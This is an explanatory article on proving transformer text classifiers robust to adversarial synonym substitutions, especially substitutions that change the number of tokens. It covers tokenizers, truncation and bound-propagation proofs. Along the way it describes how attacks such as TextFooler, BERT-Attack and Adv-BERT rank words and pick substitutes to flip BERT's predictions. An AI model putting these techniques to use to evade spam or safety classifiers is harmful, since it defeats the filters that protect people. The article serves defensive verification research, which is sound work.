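# Certifying transformer text classifiers against word substitutions that change the number of tokens

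## What does it mean to certify a text classifier against word substitutions?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that compute a vector for each unit of the text and mix these vectors in each layer. The best known is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Large language models can also classify text, but smaller networks are cheaper and faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists spam flagging and the safety screening of generated text as suitable uses for these smaller networks, and reports that they respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer. In both uses, somebody may have a reason to reword a text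 until the classifier gets it wrong.

Certifying a classifier on a given text against word substitutions means proving that no combination of allowed synonym replacements changes the predicted label. A further difficulty with BERT-style classifiers is that they process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a synonym can have more or fewer tokens than the word it replaces.

Replacing a single word can change a text classifier's prediction. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network, a simpler design than a transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The network classified "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive, but its prediction changed to negative when "gives" replaced "provides".

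Word substitutions can also fool BERT. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote an attack program called TextFooler, which ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one affects the prediction, then tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each important word. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent by changing about one word in six. However, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. That is an objection to the choice of substitutes, and a proof can work with any chosen list.

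### The threat model

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave a definition that is still in use; Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, state it in nearly the same terms. Let the text x consist of the words x₁, …, x_L, and let y be its correct label. For each position i there is a substitute set S(x, i), the words allowed in that position, and the original word x_i always belongs to it. The perturbation set contains every sentence that one can build by choosing one allowed word per position:

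B(x) = { (x̃₁, …, x̃_L) : x̃_i ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

The adversary may change all the words at once, but may not insert, delete or reorder any. A classifier f is robust at x if f(x̃) = y for every x̃ in B(x). Since B(x) includes x, the classifier must also get the original text right. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the classifier is robust. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which we have a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction is the same on all of B(x). The definition of robustness does not depend on how the adversary searches or what they know about the network.

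Jia and colleagues based their substitute sets on an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018). A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit, in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart. The sets exclude candidates that make the sentence much less probable under a language model. The earlier attack substituted one word at a time and looked up neighbours again in the altered text, so a word could move away from its original meaning over several steps, and a change at one position could add or remove options at another. Jia and colleagues fixed all the sets in advance, relative to the original sentence. This makes the choices at different positions independent, so B(x) can be described position by position without listing its members.

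Giving all synonyms the same vector would prevent the network from telling them apart, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that if neighbours of neighbours count as equivalent, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fall into a single class, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Some work also limits the number of replacements. Huang and colleagues, for instance, allowed at most δ changes per sentence, with δ between 1 and 6. This limit gives a smaller perturbation set and a weaker guarantee.

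### Too many sentences to test

The number of sentences in B(x) is the product of the sizes of the substitute sets. A 20-word review with five choices per word, including the original, has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, variants. At ten milliseconds each, the fast end of Roitman's range, a classifier would need about 30,000 years to check them one at a time, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need 30 years. Longer texts have far more variants. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, which can run to hundreds of words, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, even though many words have no substitutes.

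Testing every possible sentence becomes feasible again if the adversary can change only a few words. For example, if the adversary may replace at most three of the 20 words, with four alternatives for each, there are 76,081 possible sentences, and a computer can test them all.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack examines only a small part of B(x). TextFooler, for example, queried BERT an average of 166 times per film-review sentence. If an attack finds a sentence that changes the prediction, the classifier is not robust at x. Otherwise, it has shown only that the sentences it tried do not change the prediction.

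Huang and colleagues measured how much an attack can miss, using perturbation sets small enough to search completely. Their exhaustive search found cases that the HotFlip attack missed, including the flip from "provides" to "gives". They also trained some models on attacked sentences, a common defence called adversarial training. The table compares these models' accuracy under attack with their accuracy under exhaustive search, for up to three changes per sentence.

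| Type of change | Largest perturbation set | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 5,136 sentences | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Typing errors | 1,436,026 sentences | 74.9% | 25.8% |

The attack's estimate of robust accuracy was close to the true value for synonyms but 49 percentage points too high for typing errors. The small gap for synonyms offers little reassurance about larger perturbation sets, because the synonym sets had at most a few thousand members and nobody can run the same comparison on a set of 10¹³.

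Measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran three attacks on a BERT model that classifies one-sentence film reviews with 84.2 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 59.8 percent under the first attack, 36.5 percent under the second and 19.5 percent under the third. The attacks draw on different sets of substitutes, so the spread reflects those sets as well as the quality of the search. Still, anyone who ran only the first attack would have judged the model much more robust than someone who ran all three.

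For a fixed collection of test inputs and fixed substitute sets, the three accuracies stand in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, but it usually can't be computed exactly for perturbation sets of realistic size. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on it, and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues bounded the robust accuracy of one network between 74.2 and 75.0 percent, which is nearly exact, but that of another only between 0.3 and 35.2 percent.

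Papers do not always distinguish the two ends of the bracket. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7 percent "certified robust accuracy" on a collection of questions sorted by topic, but the two metrics they define are clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The 90.7 percent is accuracy under attack, measured only on inputs that the classifier already got right. Its clean accuracy is 63.3 percent, so it classifies roughly 57 percent of all inputs correctly both before and after that particular attack. This 57 percent belongs at the upper end of the bracket and provides no information about the lower end.

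### Sound, complete and probabilistic methods

A classifier computes a score f_c(x̃) for each label c and predicts the label with the highest score. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, describe certification as a minimisation problem. They do so for small numerical changes to an input such as an image, but the idea carries over to B(x) directly. Define the worst-case margin

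M(x) = the minimum, over all x̃ in B(x) and all labels c ≠ y, of f_y(x̃) − f_c(x̃)

If M(x) is positive, the classifier predicts the correct label for every sentence in the perturbation set. A positive lower bound on M(x) is enough to prove this, and most certification methods are ways of computing such a bound efficiently.

A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction the adversary can change. It is complete if it certifies every input x whose prediction no sentence in B(x) can change. Exhaustive search is both sound and complete. A program that never certifies any input is also sound but has no practical use, so papers report certified accuracy as well as soundness.

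Li and colleagues report that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete. Complete methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size, so methods for larger networks are sound but not complete. When such a method fails to certify an input, either the adversary can change the prediction or the lower bound was too loose to show that they cannot.

Soundness also depends on the perturbation set. A proof that omits some sentences in B(x) may be valid for a smaller set, but it is not a certificate for B(x). This matters for BERT-style models, where it is easy to omit substitutes that change the number of tokens.

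The methods discussed so far are deterministic, so they never issue a wrong certificate if the mathematics and the code are right. Probabilistic methods allow a small error rate α. Under Li and colleagues' definition, such a method must refuse to certify a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.001, it would wrongly certify, on average, at most one in a thousand inputs whose predicted label the adversary can change.

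The error comes from sampling. The usual probabilistic approach replaces the classifier f by a smoothed classifier g, which returns the most frequent prediction of f over random changes of the input. In *CluCERT* (2025), for example, the random change T masks some of the words and puts similar ones in their place, and

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(T(x)) = c is largest

Computing these probabilities exactly would again mean going through an enormous number of sentences, so the method estimates them from a sample. An unrepresentative sample can make the certificate wrong, but a correct certificate covers every sentence in the stated perturbation set, whichever one the adversary chooses. The certificate applies to g, not to the original classifier f, which may remain as easy to fool as before.

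### The parts of a BERT-style classifier

The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, but only a few of its components matter for the argument about token counts.

A subword tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. It also adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. The resulting sequence is t₁, …, t_n. The number of tokens n generally differs from the number of words L, and it can vary across the sentences in B(x) even though L is the same for all of them.

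Each token then becomes a vector. The network looks up a token embedding E(t_j), which depends only on what the token is, and adds a position embedding P(j), which depends only on where it stands:

h_j = E(t_j) + P(j)

(BERT adds a third vector that marks which half of a sentence pair a token is in. For a single text, this vector is the same at every position.) Training determines both E and P. A token that moves from position 7 to position 8 keeps its token embedding but gets a different position embedding.

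Self-attention is the step that mixes information between positions. From each h_j the network computes a query vector q_j, a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The weight that position j gives to position m is

a_jm = exp(q_j · k_m / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_j · k_l / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions l from 1 to n. This formula is the softmax. It turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position j is the weighted average Σ_m a_jm v_m. In BERT every token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, so a change to one word can affect every position within a single layer. Every token also contributes a positive term to the denominator. Three tokens with equal scores get a weight of 1/3 each, and if a fourth with the same score joins them, all four get 1/4, although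 nothing about the first three has changed.

Computers process texts in batches, adding padding tokens to the end of shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. An attention mask excludes the padding, usually by adding a very large negative number to its scores before the softmax, so that its weights are zero or practically zero. The softmax denominator is then, in effect, a sum over only the real tokens.

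ModernBERT, a newer model that *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced, does not add a position embedding to the input. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) explains that it instead rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. An extra token between them still changes that distance.

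After the last layer, the classifier must turn n vectors into one set of scores. BERT takes the final vector of the classification token at the front and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label. *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference* (2020) describes this as the most common choice and also considers ways of pooling the vectors of all positions. The simplest is to average the vectors of the real tokens, where n appears again as the divisor.

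## How does replacing one word change the number of tokens?

BERT's tokenizer represents "strength" as one token and its near-synonym "robustness" as two. The number of tokens depends only on which strings are in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and synonym lists are compiled without regard to that vocabulary.

### How WordPiece splits a word

BERT uses a tokenizer called WordPiece. The common "uncased" models first convert the text to lower case and strip the accents, according to the notes to Google's release of BERT, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020). After that, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, there are two steps:

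1. Split the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. A punctuation mark counts as a word of its own.
2. In each word, find the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, cut it off, and repeat with the remainder until nothing is left.

The vocabulary uses "##" to mark pieces that continue a word, which distinguishes them from pieces that begin one. To split "robustness", the tokenizer drops letters from the end until what is left, "robust", is in the vocabulary. The remaining "ness" matches the entry ##ness, so the word becomes robust, ##ness. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Adv-BERT*. They also report that "adversarial" becomes ad, ##vers, ##aria, ##l, so the pieces need not mean anything.

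A small change in spelling can greatly change the number of tokens. Song and colleagues use a toy vocabulary with six entries: a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. The word "abcdx" is a single token, but "abcdz" is split into four (a, ##b, ##c and ##dz). In "abcd", no entry matches the last letter, so WordPiece replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token. If a substitute set contains two words that WordPiece cannot split, the network receives the same input for both.

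Punctuation adds tokens too. The release notes show "Philammon's" split into five tokens: phil, ##am, ##mon, an apostrophe and s. A synonym list may treat "well-made" as one entry, but WordPiece splits it at the hyphen into at least three tokens.

Since WordPiece handles each word separately, a word w always takes the same number of tokens, whatever stands around it. Call this number τ(w). For a sentence x̃ in the perturbation set, the length of BERT's input is then

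n(x̃) = 2 + τ(x̃₁) + … + τ(x̃_L)

where the 2 stands for the classification token and the separator. The first token of word i stands at position 2 + τ(x̃₁) + … + τ(x̃_{i−1}), so it depends on the substitutes for all earlier words.

### Byte-pair encoding and unigram tokenization

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted a compression method called byte-pair encoding to split words. Training starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, thousands of times. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from its characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In a toy example with four merges, "lower" becomes two symbols, "low" and "er" with an end-of-word mark attached, while "lowest" becomes the five symbols "low", "e", "s", "t" and the end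 mark.

WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, so some papers call BERT's tokenizer byte-pair encoding. But WordPiece splits new text differently, taking the longest match regardless of merge order. The two methods can split the same word into different numbers of tokens even with the same vocabulary.

The unigram tokenizer, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, assigns every vocabulary entry a probability p. A split into tokens t₁, …, t_m has probability p(t₁) · … · p(t_m), and the tokenizer chooses the most probable split. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World" with one vocabulary, using between three and six tokens. During training, Kudo's method samples among such splits at random to make a translation model less sensitive to them. If a classifier did this at prediction time, the number of tokens could vary even for an unchanged text, so the count τ(w)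 makes sense only if the tokenizer always takes the most probable split.

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Tokenization algorithms*, BERT's relatives DistilBERT and Electra use WordPiece, T5 and BigBird use unigram, and language models such as Llama and Gemma use byte-pair encoding.

### When the neighbours change as well

In their usual form, these tokenizers never form a token that crosses a word boundary. Sennrich and colleagues ruled out such merges for efficiency, and Kudo followed them. Byte-pair encoding therefore splits each word independently of its neighbours. Unigram tokenization does too, because the probability of a split sentence is then a product with one factor per word, so the best split of the sentence combines the best split of each word. The formula for n(x̃) therefore applies to these tokenizers too, apart from the number of special tokens.

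Some newer tokenizers, including *SuperBPE* (2025) and *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), allow "superwords", which are tokens that span several words. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) gives the example "of the", which can be a single token. If an adversary replaces "the" with "this" and the vocabulary has no token for "of this", the single token becomes two, and the network receives a separate token for "of", which the adversary did not replace.

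In the version of SuperBPE that Schmidt and colleagues describe, a word can join a superword only if it contains a letter and is a single token by itself. A substitution can therefore affect the surrounding run of such words but nothing beyond the nearest split word, number or punctuation mark. The original SuperBPE can merge any neighbouring tokens, so it has no such boundary. In both versions, τ depends on more than the word itself, so adding up the counts from a table can give the wrong length.

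The same can happen with SentencePiece, a program that trains byte-pair and unigram tokenizers on raw text, when it is set to let tokens cross spaces. *SupraTok* (2025) uses this setting as a baseline. The same can happen in languages written without spaces. Kudo trained a tokenizer on Chinese and Japanese text that was almost unsegmented, so tokens could cross most word boundaries. Google's Chinese BERT avoids this by making every Chinese character a token. Replacing a two-character word with a three-character synonym still adds a token, but it doesn't change the tokens of neighbouring words.

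### What changes in the model's input

Every word in the sentence "its strength surprised everyone" is one BERT token. The table shows the input before and after replacing "strength" with "robustness", with both versions padded to eight positions.

| Position | Original | After the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | classification token | classification token |
| 2 | its | its |
| 3 | strength | robust |
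| 4 | surprised | ##ness |
| 5 | everyone | surprised |
| 6 | separator | everyone |
| 7 | padding | separator |
| 8 | padding | padding |

The adversary replaced only one word, but five of the eight rows changed. The one-token substitute "power" would have changed only row 3. The input now has seven real tokens instead of six, so the attention mask includes position 7. "Surprised" and "everyone" have each moved one position later, so their position embeddings are different. These changes complicate proofs that compare two inputs row by row.

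Long texts pose a further problem because BERT has a maximum input length. Both BERT and *StructBERT* (2019), which uses the same input format, have learned position embeddings for up to 512 tokens. Users often set a lower limit to save memory. The example commands for sentence classification in Google's release notes use 128 tokens, as does *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022), a study of misspellings. If a text exceeds the limit, the program usually cuts off the end.

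With a limit of 128 tokens, the two special tokens leave 126 for the text. A review might fill all 126 and end in "robustness", which takes two tokens, robust and ##ness. If the adversary replaces a one-token word near the beginning with a two-token synonym, truncation removes ##ness and the network receives "robust" instead. A three-token synonym removes the whole word.

Shortening a word has the opposite effect. It can bring in a word from beyond the limit, and the adversary may have replaced that word too. The perturbation set therefore has to include substitutes for words that the network did not read in the original text. Many texts exceed the limit. In the test collections that *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses, film reviews average 215 words, well over the limit of 128. News articles in a fake-news collection average 885 words, too long even for 512 positions.

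### Twelve patterns and seven lengths

Suppose a text has three words, A, B and C. The substitutes for A take one or two tokens, those for B take one or three, and those for C take one, two or four. A token-count pattern lists how many tokens each word takes, so (1, 3, 2) means that A takes one, B three and C two. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 patterns, but only seven possible token totals.

| Total for the three words | Patterns |
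|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 2), (2, 1, 1) |
| 5 | (1, 3, 1), (2, 1, 2) |
| 6 | (1, 1, 4), (1, 3, 2), (2, 3, 1) |
| 7 | (2, 1, 4), (2, 3, 2) |
| 8 | (1, 3, 4) |
| 9 | (2, 3, 4) |

With the special tokens, BERT's input has between 5 and 11 tokens.

It would be convenient to deal with each total length once and forget about the patterns. But sentences of the same length can have their words in different places. Here are the three patterns with a total of six, where B2 means the second token of word B:

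| Pattern | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4) | A1 | B1 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
| (1, 3, 2) | A1 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 |
| (2, 3, 1) | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 |

All three inputs have eight tokens and the same attention mask, but position 4 can hold the beginning of C, the middle of B or the beginning of B. The length alone therefore doesn't determine which tokens can appear there. Once the pattern is fixed, the list is short. Under (1, 3, 2), position 4 can hold only the second token of one of B's three-token substitutes.

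Even with a fixed pattern, the adversary can choose substitutes independently for each word, but not tokens independently within a word. If word B has two three-token substitutes that differ at every position, their tokens can be combined in eight ways, but only two of those combinations are actual substitutes.

In general, let C_i be the set of token counts that the substitutes for word i can take. The number of patterns is the product of the sizes of these sets. The number of totals is at most

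1 + Σ_i (max C_i − min C_i)

which gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 in the example. The two numbers grow very differently. Twenty words that can each take one or two tokens have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns but only 21 totals. If just five of the 20 words can change length, there are 32 patterns and six totals. The difficulty of a text therefore depends heavily on how many of its words have substitutes of different lengths.

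### How often do substitutes take several tokens?

Kokosinskii and Arefyev (2024) made the closest published measurement in *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, a paper about telling apart the senses of ambiguous words. They counted the tokens in substitutes that people had written for words in context, excluding substitutes of more than one word. XLM-R, the second model in the table, is a relative of BERT trained on 100 languages.

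| Language of the substitutes | Tokenizer | Share with more than one token |
|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | about 15% |
| English | XLM-R | 20% |
| French | XLM-R | 40% |
| German | XLM-R | 55% |

Substitutes of more than three tokens were very rare. XLM-R splits more words than BERT, even though its vocabulary is about eight times as large, because that vocabulary is shared across many languages.

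Nobody seems to have published the corresponding share for the synonym lists used in certification, such as the one by Jia and colleagues. A rough bound comes from the vocabulary behind that list, which has 50,000 words. *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes from MIMIC-III* (2020) reports that BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and many of those are word pieces or symbols. So BERT must split at least 19,000 of the 50,000 words, or nearly two in five, or else treat them as unknown. The share among the substitutes may well be lower, since the language-model filter probably removes many rare words. Running the tokenizer over the list would give the actual share.

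A proof that covers only sentences made up entirely of one-token words can leave out most of the perturbation set B(x), even if only 15 percent of the words in each substitute set take several tokens. If every word in a 20-word sentence has such a substitute set, the proof would cover 0.85²⁰, or 3.9 percent, of the sentences in B(x). If only ten of the words have substitutes and the other ten are single tokens, it would cover 20 percent.

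The way a substitution list is made can also hide how often substitutions change the number of tokens. One popular method blanks out a word and uses a BERT-style model to fill the gap. With one blank, the model can only propose single tokens, so the list would contain hardly any multi-token words. To avoid this, Kokosinskii and Arefyev tried one, two and three blanks in turn. They also trained a model to extend a word piece by piece, so that it can build "capybaras" from three tokens.

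### How attacks match words with their pieces

Attack programs have the same mismatch, since they replace words but rely on a network that works with tokens. BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, first ranks the words by how far the correct label's score falls when each one is blanked out. It then runs a second BERT model on the full sentence and keeps the K most likely tokens at each position.

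If the word being replaced is a single token, these K predictions are the candidates, after a filter removes very common words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. If the word is split into t tokens, each token has K predictions, which gives Kᵗ combinations. The program joins each combination back into a word, uses BERT to score how natural it is, and keeps the best K. With K = 50, a two-token word like "robustness" has 2,500 combinations, and a four-token word like "adversarial" has 6.25 million.

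BERT-Attack replaces a one-token word with another single token, and a word split into t pieces with t other pieces, so it never tries a two-token synonym for a one-token word. Even so, it cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9 to 11.4 percent by changing 4.4 percent of the words. A classifier that withstood BERT-Attack would still have been tested against almost no substitutions that change the number of tokens. TextFooler picks its candidates from word vectors, before any tokenizer is involved, so it can change the number of tokens freely.

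Joining pieces into a word and tokenizing it again does not always return the same pieces. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. Their attack splits each chosen word into at least three pieces and searches for replacements for the middle ones. When the finished text was tokenized again, 31.2 percent of the attacked words split into different pieces. For instance, bo, ##sl, ##on became bos, ##lon, which is one token fewer. Only 3 percent of the attacks failed as a result. An attacker can tolerate these changes because running the classifier on the final text shows whether the attack worked. A proof has no such check, so it has to use the pieces that the tokenizer actually produces.

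Adv-BERT, by Sun and colleagues, uses typing errors. It computes a gradient for each token, traces the token with the largest gradient back to its word, misspells that word, and tokenizes the text again. One typing error chosen this way lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9 to 69.0 percent, while an error in a random word lowered it to 86.1 percent. Sun and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer is responsible. Changing "inspire" to "inspird" produces the tokens ins, ##pi, and ##rd, which have nothing in common with the original word. Extra letters did the least damage of any error type, and they often leave most of the tokens intact. For example, "robustnesss" becomes robust, ##ness, and ##s. The input grows by a token but the informative tokens remain, so the accuracy loss probably comes more from losing familiar tokens than from the change in length. The experiment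 did not vary the two separately.

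## How are transformers certified when the number of tokens is fixed?

Suppose every substitute has as many tokens as the word it replaces. Then every sentence in the perturbation set B(x) gives an input of the same length n, and each position has a fixed list of possible tokens. The position embedding is the same for every token on the list, so only the token embedding added to it is uncertain.

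Most deterministic certification methods for transformers assume a fixed number of tokens and use bound propagation. They enclose the possible vectors at each position in a simple shape, compute a new shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from it, and repeat this for each later layer. The last shape bounds the label scores, which gives the lower bound on the worst-case margin M(x) that a certificate needs. The methods differ mainly in the shape they use. Simple shapes take little compute, but they also contain vectors that no sentence produces, and this excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

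### Boxes around the substitutes

The simplest shape is a box, which limits each coordinate separately. For example, suppose a word has two synonyms, each word's vector has two coordinates, a and b, and the first layer computes z = 2a − b.

| Word | a | b | z = 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First synonym | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second synonym | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The smallest box around the three vectors has a between 1 and 2 and b between 1 and 3. Since b has a negative weight, the lowest z in the box combines the lowest a with the highest b, which gives 2·1 − 3 = −1. The highest z is 2·2 − 1 = 3. The box gives the interval [−1, 3], although the three words only produce values between 0 and 3. The −1 comes from the corner (1, 3), which is not the vector of any of the words. If the next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the interval becomes [0, 3].

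Interval bound propagation repeats such steps for every number in the network. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both adapted it from image classification to text in 2019. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper limits.

Huang and colleagues avoided the empty corner in the first layer by enclosing the inputs in a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. In the example, the hull is the triangle whose corners are the three word vectors. A linear function on a triangle takes its smallest and largest values at the corners, so the method can pass each word through the layer and note the smallest and largest results, here 0 and 3, without computing the hull. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary intervals.

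A convex hull can also enclose all sentences with up to δ changed words without a corner for every combination of substitutions. If individual substitutions change the input z₀ by d₁, …, d_δ, then making them all gives z₀ + d₁ + … + d_δ, which is the average of the δ points z₀ + δ·d_k. The hull therefore needs only z₀ and one corner per single substitution, but these corners lie δ times as far from z₀ as the actual substitutes.

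Jia and colleagues also made the boxes fit better by passing each word vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box. Training could then arrange synonyms into a shape that a box encloses well. When they drew the boxes around the original word vectors instead, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2 percent certified accuracy on their development data.

### Training for tight bounds

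Interval bounds are nearly useless on a network trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues therefore included the bound in the training objective:

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over all substitutions)

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Training starts with boxes shrunk towards the original words and gradually enlarges them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by five percentage points.

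The table shows results for IMDB film reviews and for SNLI, where the network classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the adversary could change only the second sentence.

| Network | Task | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | IMDB | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional | IMDB | With bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
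| Recurrent (LSTM) | IMDB | With bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| With attention | SNLI | Ordinary | 1.4% | 40.3% |
| With attention | SNLI | With bounds | 72.4% | 73.7% |

Training with bounds took two to four times as long per pass over the data and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

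The LSTM did worst among the networks trained this way. Jia and colleagues suspect that looseness builds up along the long chain of computations it performs as it reads a text word by word. A deep transformer also has a long chain. The attention network in the table is much simpler, because it uses attention to compare two sentences and has no stack of self-attention layers.

### When both factors are uncertain

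A linear layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. Self-attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and a substitution can change both factors in each product.

Intervals can handle this. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], the extremes of xy are among the four products of endpoints. For the softmax, Jia and colleagues observed that a token's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

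largest weight of token c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j))

A token's attention weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and the other tokens' scores are at their lower limits, and smallest when these limits are swapped. With three tokens whose scores all lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787.

Both limits are correct for a single token, but applying them to all three tokens at once allows impossible combinations. The three weights always add up to 1, yet the intervals permit any total from 0.19 to 2.36. The next step averages the value vectors with these weights, so its bounds have to account for all of those totals. Intervals don't record how the quantities in a network depend on one another, and attention relies on such dependence throughout.

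### Linear bounds on a product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first certification method designed for transformers. It preserves some of the dependence by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of earlier quantities. For a product z = xy on a rectangle, the bounds are

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

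The lower bound holds because x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, so (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives the inequality. The upper bound follows in the same way from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0.

If x ranges from −1 to 2 and y from 1 to 3, the lower bound is x − y + 1 and the upper bound is 3x − y + 3.

| Point (x, y) | Lower bound | xy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
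| (−1, 3) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0.5, 2), the centre | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Each bound is a plane that touches the surface z = xy along two adjacent edges of the rectangle. The gap between them is largest at the corner opposite the one where those edges meet, where it equals the rectangle's area, 6. The average gap is a quarter of that, 1.5.

At the corner (2, 1), the upper plane gives a bound of 8, which is worse than the interval bound of 6. But planes can give tighter bounds in later steps. Suppose the network then computes xy − 3x. Intervals put both xy and 3x between −3 and 6, so they only bound the difference above by 9. With the upper plane, the 3x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 3 − y, which is at most 2, the true maximum.

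For the softmax, Shi and colleagues combine several bounds of this kind:

1. Bound the exponential of each score between two straight lines. The exponential curves upwards, so the line through its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it.
2. Add these bounds to get bounds on the denominator.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator by two lines in the same way.
4. Multiply each exponential by this reciprocal, using the planes for xy.

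The method then uses the planes again when it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors. The first step must keep the lower bound on the denominator above zero, because otherwise the reciprocal would have no upper limit. For a score between −1 and 1, the tangent at the midpoint is 1 + x, which is zero at x = −1. The method therefore uses the tangent at −0.01 instead, which stays just above zero on the whole interval.

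### Working backwards and forwards

The verifier combines the linear bounds on single operations into a bound on the output by working backwards. It starts with the margin between two labels and bounds it by a linear function of the last layer's values. It then replaces those values with their own linear bounds, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower bound of each value with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each value with a negative one. Terms can cancel along the way, as 3x did above.

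The result is a linear function of the embeddings. Shi and colleagues let the embedding at a chosen position move anywhere within a distance ε of the original, and a short formula gives the function's minimum over that ball. For a list of synonyms, one can instead evaluate the function at each synonym's vector and keep the smallest value. Each position contributes a separate term, so one can minimize over each position separately, without enumerating whole sentences.

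Working backwards through self-attention takes a lot of computation because every output position depends on every input position. With n positions and m steps in the network, the number of coefficient matrices grows like m²n². Shi and colleagues reduce this growth to m²n by working forwards inside each attention layer, where they express everything directly in terms of the altered embeddings, and backwards elsewhere. On small networks tested with film-review sentences from the SST collection, the combined method took 24 seconds and the purely backward method took 179, and both certified an average distance of 0.439. Working only forwards took 13 seconds but certified an average distance of 0.366.

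The saving depends on only a few positions changing, because the forward step keeps coefficients for every altered embedding. It is much smaller when an adversary can replace every word.

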